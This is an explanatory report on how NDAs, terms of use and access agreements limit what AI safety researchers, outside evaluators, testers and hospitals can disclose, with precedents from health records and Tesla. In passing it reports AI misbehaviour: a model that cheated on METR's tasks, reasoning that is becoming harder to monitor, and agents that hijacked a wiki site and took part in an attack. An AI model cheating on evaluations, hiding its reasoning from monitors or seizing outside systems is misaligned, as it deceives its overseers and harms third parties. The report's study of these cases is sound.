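OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks in September 2026, as a press article had apparently revealed part of the design of its newest model. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals came a few weeks after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer who allegedly bugged a meeting room used for sensitive discussions. None of the reports connects that engineer to the three researchers, but the arrest helps explain why a security team might treat an unexplained leak as possible espionage and ask to see people's phones.

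A company in that position can't rely on good intentions for its security. When information leaves through an unapproved channel, its investigators usually can't tell at first whether the sender was a conscientious researcher or someone working for a rival. Even a trustworthy recipient may keep the information on a poorly protected phone. If staff can decide which outsiders to tell, the company loses track of who holds its secrets and may weaken its trade-secret claims. In the statement quoted by ABC News, OpenAI said its work depends on "a high degree of trust".

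This argument justifies requiring approved devices and a record of what leaves the company. It would probably justify dismissing someone who knowingly passed model designs to an outsider over a private chat. It explains Wang's case much less well, since his reported offence was opening an email inside the company. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI gave Korbak no written reasons, if his account is accurate. Telling Korbak which of his own messages broke which rule would have revealed no sensitive details he didn't already know, though the company might not want to repeat such details in public or discuss staff in the press.

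The same fact about Astra can be both a trade secret and a safety warning. Developers currently catch some bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A design that hides more of this reasoning may be commercially valuable, but it also weakens one of the main ways of noticing misbehaviour. Korbak had worked on finding out why monitorability dropped in Astra-class models. People who do this work need to discuss the problem with other experts, and their knowledge of it makes them obvious people to question after a leak.

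### Earlier disputed dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. He maintained that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three external researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company dismissed Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the safety team, on similar grounds. Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI, much like Balesni's, was over whether a document that an employee considers harmless is still confidential.

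In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed its vice-president of product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and that the company dismissed her after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She denied discriminating against anyone, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

### Whether the law protects talking to an outside evaluator

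The three researchers probably were not whistleblowers in the legal sense, although critics were calling them that within hours of the first reports. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, as saying that existing law protects California whistleblowers who report internally or to the government or law enforcement, but not those who disclose information to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that would cover a disclosure to an external AI safety organisation, and said that such a disclosure "probably shouldn't be" protected. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly, because he did not know what the employees had shared or with whom.

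His view that the law shouldn't protect such disclosures is easy to defend. A regulator has legal duties and can face consequences for mishandling a secret. A private safety group may be careful, but anyone can found one, and its staff may later join a rival developer. A rule that protected disclosures to any "safety organisation" would need a test for which ones qualified. Until such a test exists, an employee with a serious enough concern can take it to the state Attorney General under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers.

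The researchers' best reply is that much of their case concerns permission, which whistleblower law does not address. A whistleblower reveals something the employer wants to keep secret. Korbak, by his account, was talking to METR because OpenAI had assigned him to. He could not sensibly have reported to the Attorney General instead, since his task was to help METR understand what had happened. He needed to know which questions he could answer. According to the letter, if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone at OpenAI is "left guessing where the line is".

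Unclear confidentiality rules are especially harmful when an evaluator has little time. Nolan notes that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days inside the company after the Hugging Face attack. If a technical contact had to wait two days for a lawyer to approve an unusual answer, a third of the visit would be gone. A contact who feared dismissal would still be wise to wait. The company could then truthfully announce that it had given evaluators access, even though they had learned little from the people they met.

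Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing it. On 12 September Sam Altman endorsed giving evaluators "employee-like access", and about two weeks later the company's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The dismissals followed within days. The contrast is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it proves hypocrisy only if the employees' sharing was the kind the company had promised. A company can give METR access to its records and still object to an employee discussing model designs with someone on Signal.

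Clearer rules would help OpenAI as well as its staff. The company could name the people who may speak to an evaluator, list the subjects they may discuss and the apps they may use, and appoint someone to settle doubtful questions the same day. An employee who ignored such rules would have little ground for complaint. The argument that the boundaries were unclear is therefore strongest for Korbak, whose rules were apparently changing as he worked. It is weaker for any private chats outside an assigned project, and it has little bearing on Wang's case.

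### The letter from House Democrats

Members of Congress were already pressing OpenAI about its security incidents. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, had led dozens of them in requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic. He complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither company's answer was as transparent as the members had asked.

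On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that they asked 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and sought a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

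Specific answers to these questions would fill most of the gaps in the public account, but a letter from twenty members cannot compel a company to give them. The promise would also need careful wording, because OpenAI already says it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. It could agree to the request without changing how it treats someone who tells an outsider.

The letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers said OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar's earlier letter did not mention these warnings. If the account is accurate, the two employees used the approved internal route, as a confidentiality policy is supposed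 to encourage, and Congress learned of their warning from a newspaper.

In the week of the dismissals, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models, Nolan reports. A confidentiality agreement could not lawfully stop the three researchers from telling his office what they know about those incidents, but OpenAI could still object if they told METR the same things.

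## Access terms for outside testers and researchers

What outsiders may reveal depends largely on how they got access. METR has signed contracts of its own, so it can't freely publish what a developer's staff tell it, even when they have permission to talk to it. The tester who reproduces the missing allergies in an unreleased model is in a similar position.

Contracted evaluators such as METR negotiate an agreement with the developer and may see its internal records. Invited testers accept the rules of a particular exercise, such as a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Independent researchers open an account under the same terms of use as any other customer. The table shows the usual arrangements.

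| Tester | What they sign | Who can review or delay publication | Likely sanction for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluator | Negotiated access agreement, usually with an NDA | The developer, which can normally remove non-public information | Loss of access, claim for breach of contract |
| Invited tester or bug-bounty participant | Programme rules, sometimes with an NDA | The developer, often until it has fixed the flaw | Removal from the programme, loss of the reward, lawsuit under an NDA |
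| Independent researcher | Terms of use | Normally nobody | Closed account, more rarely a lawsuit |

Independent researchers have the most freedom to publish, but they can usually study only the model's answers. Evaluators inside the company may learn why a model fails, but they may need permission to disclose the reason.

### METR's agreements and company review

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023 under NDAs and had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. It now publishes much more, though often after the developer has checked the text. METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with a notice that it had worked under a "standard NDA" and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR included the same notice in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

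METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential material and intellectual property, and would not judge the conclusions. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

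That right could have affected what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate how long a software task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion.

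The known redactions from this kind of review are fairly modest. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the redactions in METR's GPT-5 report covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

Confidentiality also restricts conversation within METR. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for its own information. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer's plans, but an evaluator who finds something odd may have few colleagues to ask.

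Developers may be able to see what outside evaluators are doing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether they keep records of outside testers' exchanges with unreleased models. One said it would ask evaluators for permission to keep the relevant records. Another offered not to retain data if asked, where technically feasible. An evaluator that wants to keep its test questions secret, so that nobody can train a model on them, also has to negotiate for that.

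METR obtained better terms for a joint exercise with several companies in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the publication, although they could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. They could also leave unannounced before approving the use of that information, so a company that disliked the direction of the work could drop out without readers knowing it had taken part.

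### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach took place on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, under contract to METR.

OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The evaluators' first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. Their second report noted that the data was incomplete, which led to a third visit on 15 and 16 August and a broader set of transcripts. Nolan notes that OpenAI still faced criticism for allowing too little time and access.

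OpenAI also limited METR's investigation of the agents' behavior to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope left out OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, so METR had no mandate to judge the company's response.

The agreement let METR describe the general scope and terms of its work, and let OpenAI redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The report came out on 26 August, ten days after the last visit,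 so the review can't have caused much delay.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It depends on developers more for access than for money. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this worry affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Few evaluators are so candid. The problem would remain even if OpenAI gave up every right to redact, because METR would still need developers to invite it to investigate future incidents.

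### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Altman endorsed employee-like access in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. The two companies then moved at different speeds.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would see that material and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

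The first results appeared three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

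A reader therefore knows what METR concluded and roughly how much of the reasoning is missing, but can't check that reasoning. The arrangement did leave room for disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

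OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

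Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. They will have six weeks with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

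Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more serious because one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so an evaluator under these terms could not have published its findings about that model. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

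Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Under the terms of the agreement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

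Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system missed a serious failure. Apollo would need to find the failure in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it, and asking might well identify the engineer. The rule guards against publishing gossip and may reassure managers who would otherwise keep staff away from the evaluators, but it is less likely to reassure the engineer, particularly after the dismissals in October.

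Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that, while it may satisfy the White House accord, it falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's description of the pilot makes the shortfall hard to dispute. OpenAI may still close the gap. It and Transluce have agreed to aim for a follow-up with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

### Invited testers and bug bounties

Most invited testers have far less bargaining power than METR. They usually accept the developer's rules as written, and the developer chooses the model, the testing period and the kind of flaw it will pay for.

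Some programmes impose complete secrecy. In 2025 OpenAI invited selected testers to look for weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse and offered $25,000 for the most serious kind of discovery. An NDA covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications. A rule this broad stops testers from publishing a working attack, which is easy to justify, but it also stops them from revealing that the safeguards failed, how many attempts it took, or whether the company fixed the problem.

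OpenAI's ordinary disclosure rules are milder. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated in November 2025, invites good-faith hackers to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". In a related policy on assigning public reference numbers to vulnerabilities, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. It asks people not to "share or publicize the vulnerability details" while it works on a fix, and promises to keep their reports confidential too.

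Waiting for a fix makes sense for ordinary software, where a programmer can correct the faulty code and users can install the update. But a model's tendency to leave out allergies may have no complete fix. The developer might reduce it from one summary in 200 to one in 2,000 and keep working on it for years. If the tester stays quiet until the work is finished, hospitals may never learn about the remaining errors.

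The hospital fault might not qualify for a reward. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of a model's answers and directed people to a separate feedback form. Under its current policies, AI safety issues still have separate reporting channels from security vulnerabilities.

The usual penalty for breaking a programme's rules is loss of access. Companies need to be able to remove people who abuse a test, but Sayidali and colleagues worry that a developer could use the same power against a tester who finds something inconvenient. A tester who suspects this can do little, because the company isn't obliged to invite anyone to the next round.

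### Independent researchers and the terms of use

OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering and on bypassing its safety measures has close equivalents at other developers:

- Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 prohibited reverse engineering its services or reducing them to "human-readable form". Its usage policy of September 2025 banned deliberately getting around a model's safeguards to obtain harmful output "without prior authorization from Anthropic".
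- Google's terms of service of May 2024 prohibited reverse engineering "to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information". They also banned adversarial prompting, which means writing inputs designed to make a model misbehave, "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs".

Google and Anthropic allow some adversarial testing, but only with their approval. To test a safeguard, a researcher must join an official programme, obtain permission or risk losing their account. The allergy fault is easier to study because the researcher can give the model invented patient notes and count the omissions without attacking any safeguards. But an automated test with 50,000 notes could still break the terms or trigger abuse detection.

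Losing an account can end a project, because the researcher may no longer be able to repeat the experiment, check whether a newer version has the same fault, or answer reviewers who ask for more data. A company can also close the account before the researcher has published anything, when nobody outside knows there is a dispute.

Models with downloadable weights avoid most of this problem, because researchers can run them on computers other than the developer's. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". Outsiders can also discover failures from traces left online. Nolan reports that independent researchers revealed how OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site. The company had reportedly known about the hijacking for months.

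### The legal risk in the United States

Breaking the terms of use is normally a breach of contract. Two federal laws can make it more serious, but how far they apply to AI testing is uncertain.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. It allows criminal charges and, in some circumstances, lawsuits by companies that have lost at least $5,000 in a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who had searched a database for an improper purpose had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database.

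By that reasoning, a researcher who asks forbidden questions through a valid account probably doesn't commit computer fraud. The risk grows if the researcher opens a new account under a different name after the company has closed the first and told them to stay out. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether a test for racial bias or missing allergies counts as security research.

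Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress had in mind measures such as film encryption. A company could argue that its model's software is a copyrighted work and that a safeguard or account block controls access to it. The argument may well fail, since getting a chatbot to answer a question it is meant to refuse does not obviously give anyone access to its code.

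But a court can award damages of between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If it treated 1,000 test prompts as separate acts, the minimum would be $200,000, which is enough to make a university's lawyers cautious even if they expect to win. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. It acknowledged that the research was important but found that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, including their power to close accounts, which an exemption would not change.

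### Why companies want limits

When someone tries hundreds of ways to obtain instructions for a weapon, the developer usually can't tell whether that person is a graduate student or a criminal, and a criminal would claim to be a student. If the company had to leave such accounts open, it would weaken one of its few defences against misuse. The risk of exposing unfixed flaws or other customers' data is another reason for caution.

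Researchers can reply that criminals ignore the terms, so a broad ban mostly deters people who intend to report what they find. The companies also acknowledge that they need outsiders. OpenAI describes third-party assessments as protection against "self-confirmation", a team's tendency to find what it expects. A developer can require researchers to use invented data, stop if they encounter personal information, and report dangerous flaws privately first. It can set these conditions without choosing which researchers may look or keeping a flaw secret indefinitely.

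The argument about misuse is strongest for tests that produce dangerous material and weak for tests that measure, for example, how often a model omits an allergy from fictional patient notes.

### Safe harbours and coordinated flaw disclosure

Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend the researcher's account for that research. The second promise matters because a company can close an account far more cheaply and quickly than it can sue.

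One response to the objection that anyone could claim to be a researcher is to have universities or other trusted bodies, rather than the developer, vet applicants. A company could also offer a fair appeal against suspensions. Either approach would reduce the company's ability to favour friendly researchers, but outside vetting costs money, and a person without a university post might find it harder to qualify.

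The 2024 proposal protects the researcher but leaves open what should happen to the finding. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They borrowed from software security, where a researcher typically tells the company first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period, often 90 days. Their proposal has three parts:

- Researchers would file standard reports that identify the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it, while following agreed rules of conduct.
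- Developers would run disclosure programmes covering a wide range of flaws, with legal protection for people who report them.
- A coordination centre would pass reports to everyone affected, including other developers whose models may share the flaw.

If the tester in the hospital example sent a report to the developer under this system, the centre could also alert rival developers and the companies that had built medical software on the model. Under a typical bug bounty, the report goes to one company, which has no general duty to forward it.

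Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, though the limits of those categories were unclear. When the paper came out, Anthropic and Meta already offered some legal protection for good-faith security research, but each company kept the power to decide whether researchers criticising its products had acted in good faith.

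The largest gap is account access. A promise not to sue doesn't oblige a company to keep an account open, and the exceptions in Google's and Anthropic's terms depend on prior approval. Protection for "security research" may also not cover failures that hurt people without an attacker, such as the missing allergy. A developer's promise binds only that developer, so if a researcher tests the model through a hospital software supplier, the supplier can still close the account or sue.

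## Contracts that bind customers, users and people who settle claims

A hospital that uses note-summarising software every day may learn more about its faults than any outside tester, but what the hospital can share depends on its contract with the supplier. Drivers and chatbot users accept shorter agreements, usually without reading them. People injured by a product may accept new restrictions in return for money.

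### What business customers agree to

A confidentiality clause can stop a customer from disclosing much about a fault even when the customer owns the model's output, as it does under the OpenAI Services Agreement. Suppose the hospital reports the missing allergies to the supplier, whose support team replies that forty other hospitals have the same problem and that a fix is two months away. That reply is probably the supplier's confidential information. The hospital could describe what happened on its own wards, but could not disclose that the fault was widespread or that the supplier knew about it.

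Customers also withhold information on a supplier's behalf. *Prevalence of electronic screening for sepsis in National Health Service acute hospitals* reports how English hospital trusts responded to questions about the algorithms behind their sepsis alerts, which warn staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection. One trust refused to answer, saying that doing so would be likely to "prejudice the commercial interests of the supplier". Another described the algorithms as "proprietary knowledge". A third did not know exactly how its own alert worked. Staff there could report that an alert had failed, but they would struggle to explain why.

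Liability terms discourage reporting less directly. AI suppliers commonly provide a service "as is" and cap damages at about what the customer paid over the previous year. If a hospital pays $120,000 a year and a patient wins $2 million from it, the hospital may recover no more than $120,000 from the supplier. The hospital then has its own reason to keep quiet, since a public account of the fault could help the next patient prove that it knew about the fault and kept using the software.

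Some suppliers also disclaim the uses most likely to cause harm. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes (software that drafts notes from consultations), reports that Ontario warns health organisations about vendors that disclaim use in "high-risk contexts", because health care is usually high-risk. A vendor with this disclaimer can respond to a fault report by blaming the hospital for using the product.

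### Bans on publishing benchmark results

Some software licences forbid customers to publish the results of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing products) without the vendor's consent. Database specialists call this restriction a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle responded by adding the restriction to its licences.

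Vendors argue that a badly configured test can make a good product look poor, especially when a rival runs it. Requiring testers to publish their methods would address this fair concern without letting vendors approve flattering results and block the rest, as a consent requirement does.

The best-known legal challenge concerned Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software. Its terms forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without permission. In 1999 *Network World* published an unfavourable review of the company's firewall, and the company cited the ban when it demanded a retraction. New York's Attorney General, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company in 2002.

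A New York court ruled against the company in January 2003, on fairly narrow grounds. The licence had listed the ban among several "rules and regulations", which could lead buyers to think that the law itself prohibited reviews. The court found this deceptive and ordered the company to stop using the clause. The ruling does not rule out a benchmark ban that is clearly only a contract term.

In 2026 benchmark bans do little to restrain tests of the leading language models, since outside groups constantly publish comparisons of them. OpenAI's 2025 business terms restrict reverse engineering, data extraction and the development of competing models, but contain no general ban on benchmarks. Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, which sell access to many AI models, have set milder terms that let customers publish results if they give enough detail for others to repeat the test and allow the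 provider to test the customers' products in return.

Specialised vendors are harder to assess because they often negotiate contracts privately, and no public register shows which of them ban benchmarks. A ban by one of these vendors would also matter more, because only a paying hospital can compare two medical summarisers on its own wards, while anyone can open a chatbot account and measure the chatbot's errors.

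### How health-software contracts hid safety problems

The clearest precedent comes from electronic health record systems, which hospitals use to keep patients' notes and order drugs. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, warned that restrictive contracts were adding to gaps in knowledge about safety risks, according to Healthcare Dive. Four years later Politico obtained 11 contracts from hospitals that used six of the largest vendors, and ten of them restricted what the hospitals could reveal.

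Becker's Hospital Review's *Investigation reveals 'gag clauses' built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts* describes the clauses more cautiously, as terms vendors could use to block disclosure of much of the information about their products. Eleven contracts from three states can't show how common the practice was nationally, and WBUR (2019) noted that there was no official count. Vendors said they only wanted to protect intellectual property, but David Classen, who co-authored the 2011 warning, told Politico that insiders considered the confidentiality and intellectual property clauses the biggest barriers to reporting harm.

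Khairat, Coleman and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, asked people who work with electronic health record (EHR) systems whether they could publish screenshots with research on the software's usability. Of 126 respondents, 63% said they could not, 21% said they could do so freely, and the rest needed permission or were unsure. The researchers had approached about 3,000 people, so those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. One hospital's chief informatics officer described a vendor document that set out the limits on screenshots and added, "I'm not allowed to share the document describing the limitations."

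When software has a display fault, such as cutting off the end of a drug's name, a screenshot would show other hospitals what to look for, while a written description may not.

### What the Cures Act rule protects

Congress responded with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a federal certification programme for health software, issued a rule on communications under the Act in 2020.

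The rule, which eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications* sets out in full, protects communications on six subjects:

- how usable the software is;
- how well it exchanges information with other systems;
- its security;
- users' experiences with it;
- the developer's business practices in exchanging health records;
- how people have used it.

A developer may restrict communications on these subjects only where the rule allows. It may not restrict certain reports at all, even if they contain trade secrets. These include hazard reports made to government agencies, accreditation bodies and patient safety organisations (which collect and study reports of medical errors). The table shows how the rule applies to the missing allergies if the summariser is part of a certified product.

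| Communication | Can the software developer restrict it? |
|---|---|
| A doctor reports the hazard to a government agency | No, even if the report includes confidential information |
| A doctor describes the missing allergies in a blog post | Generally no |
| A researcher publishes a screenshot | Only in part: it can forbid alterations other than notes and resizing, and more images than the point requires |
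| The hospital publishes details of software running in the background | Yes |
| A tester publishes a fault learned about only in testing before release | Yes, though it generally can't restrict discussion of the software's listed subjects after release |
| The developer's own engineer tells a journalist | Yes |
| The developer's own engineer reports the hazard to a government agency | No |

The rule allows developers to restrict what their own staff communicate, but ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) explains that this exception does not apply to communications with the strongest protection. An engineer at a certified developer therefore has a right to report a hazard, even if a confidentiality agreement forbids it.

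The rule also forbids developers from making, renewing or enforcing contracts that break it. If an existing contract contains a forbidden clause, the developer must remove it the next time the contract is renewed or changed, and until then must tell customers every year that it won't enforce the clause. Vendors have published such notices, including NextGen's *Important Communications Condition and Maintenance of Certification Notice* and ModMed's *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*. A developer that enforces a forbidden clause risks losing its certification. The rule also protects against retaliation and intimidation.

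Anyone who publishes still faces some uncertainty, because the guide lets developers sue over false statements or infringement of their intellectual property, and an infringement suit does not automatically count as retaliation. A small clinic might well delete a legitimate screenshot rather than argue about copyright with its main software supplier.

The rule binds software developers, including hospitals that develop and certify their own systems. Those hospitals may not silence the staff who use the systems, but a hospital that buys a system can still require its doctors to clear public statements with management. Khairat and colleagues found restrictions even at institutions with in-house or open-source systems, which suggests that vendors were not the only obstacle.

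### Whether the rule covers AI tools

The communications rule still stood in December 2026, despite a broad deregulatory revision of the certification programme. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven in October. The text of the revision, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), lists changes to five sets of obligations on developers, but none to the communications rule. Most of the changes take effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

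Whether the rule covers an AI tool depends on how the hospital obtained it. ONC's guide treats decision support, alerts and error handling as part of usability, so doctors can discuss an AI feature built into certified software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software, according to National Law Review.

If the hospital instead buys its summariser from an AI company with no certified products, the rule does not apply to their contract. One hospital could therefore be free to discuss a fault publicly while another has to keep the same fault confidential. The protection also does not cover uncertified add-ons, which a certified developer may sell too, and a doctor looking at the screen may be unable to tell which parts are certified.

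Even for certified products, the developer can prohibit public discussion of algorithms that run in the background. A doctor may reveal that a product's summary omitted a penicillin allergy, but perhaps not the hidden instructions that caused the omission. The doctor could still give those instructions to a government agency when reporting the hazard.

The October revision makes customers' accounts of AI tools more valuable. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes the "AI model card" that developers have had to supply with predictive tools in certified software, covering known risks, training data and outside validation. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule drops this requirement. Hospitals will have to rely more on what suppliers volunteer and what other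 customers are willing to tell them.

### What changed after the ban

The ban seems to have had little effect on whether researchers publish screenshots. In *Electronic health record “gag clauses” and the prevalence of screenshots*, Bapna, Miller and Ratwani (2023) reviewed articles about the safety and usability of electronic health records. Between 2015 and 2019, 6 of 79 relevant articles (7.6%) included a screenshot of the system, compared with 3 of 40 (7.5%) after the ban. The share that lacked a screenshot but would have benefited from one rose from 10% to 20%.

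The numbers are small, and some of the later articles may have been written while the old clauses still applied. The study also counts journal articles, so it can't show whether hospitals sent more hazard reports to the authorities, the kind of disclosure the rule protects most.

Bapna and colleagues suggest that authors may not understand the rule, or may fear retaliation from a vendor their hospital relies on for fixes and upgrades. The American Medical Association's guidance *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* uses the same findings to urge hospital leaders and journal editors to tell doctors about their rights. An annual notice to the hospital's contracts department probably won't reach a doctor deciding whether to include a picture.

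### Tesla's testers and the road-safety regulator

In October 2020 Tesla released an early version of its "Full Self-Driving" software to selected employees and customers. The software could steer a car through city streets and handle traffic signals, but a driver had to supervise it. Testers used it on public roads, so a fault could injure people who had never agreed to take part in the test.

Vice obtained the NDA for Tesla's testers in September 2021. Electrek reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, soon took an interest in it. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2021) referred to reports that the agreement limited what negative information testers could share about the software and barred them from speaking to certain people.

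The regulator relies on drivers' reports to find defects, and it called any agreement that might "prevent or dissuade" testers from reporting safety concerns to it "unacceptable". It also objected to limits on what testers could share publicly, because these reduced the safety information available to it. Investigators can learn from a YouTube video as well as from a formal complaint. A ban on negative clips could also mislead other drivers. If 100 recorded drives include 10 failures, and testers post half of the successful drives but only a fifth of the failures, viewers see 45 successes and 2 failures, so the apparent failure rate falls from 10% to about 4%.

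NHTSA attached a legally binding demand for copies of the NDAs that employees and customers had accepted, and for information on how they had accepted them and whether Tesla imposed similar terms on ordinary owners who used its Autopilot driver-assistance system. NHTSA defined an NDA to include any agreement that discouraged discussion "in any way". Tesla had until 1 November to answer under oath and faced penalties of up to $22,992 a day if it failed to respond fully.

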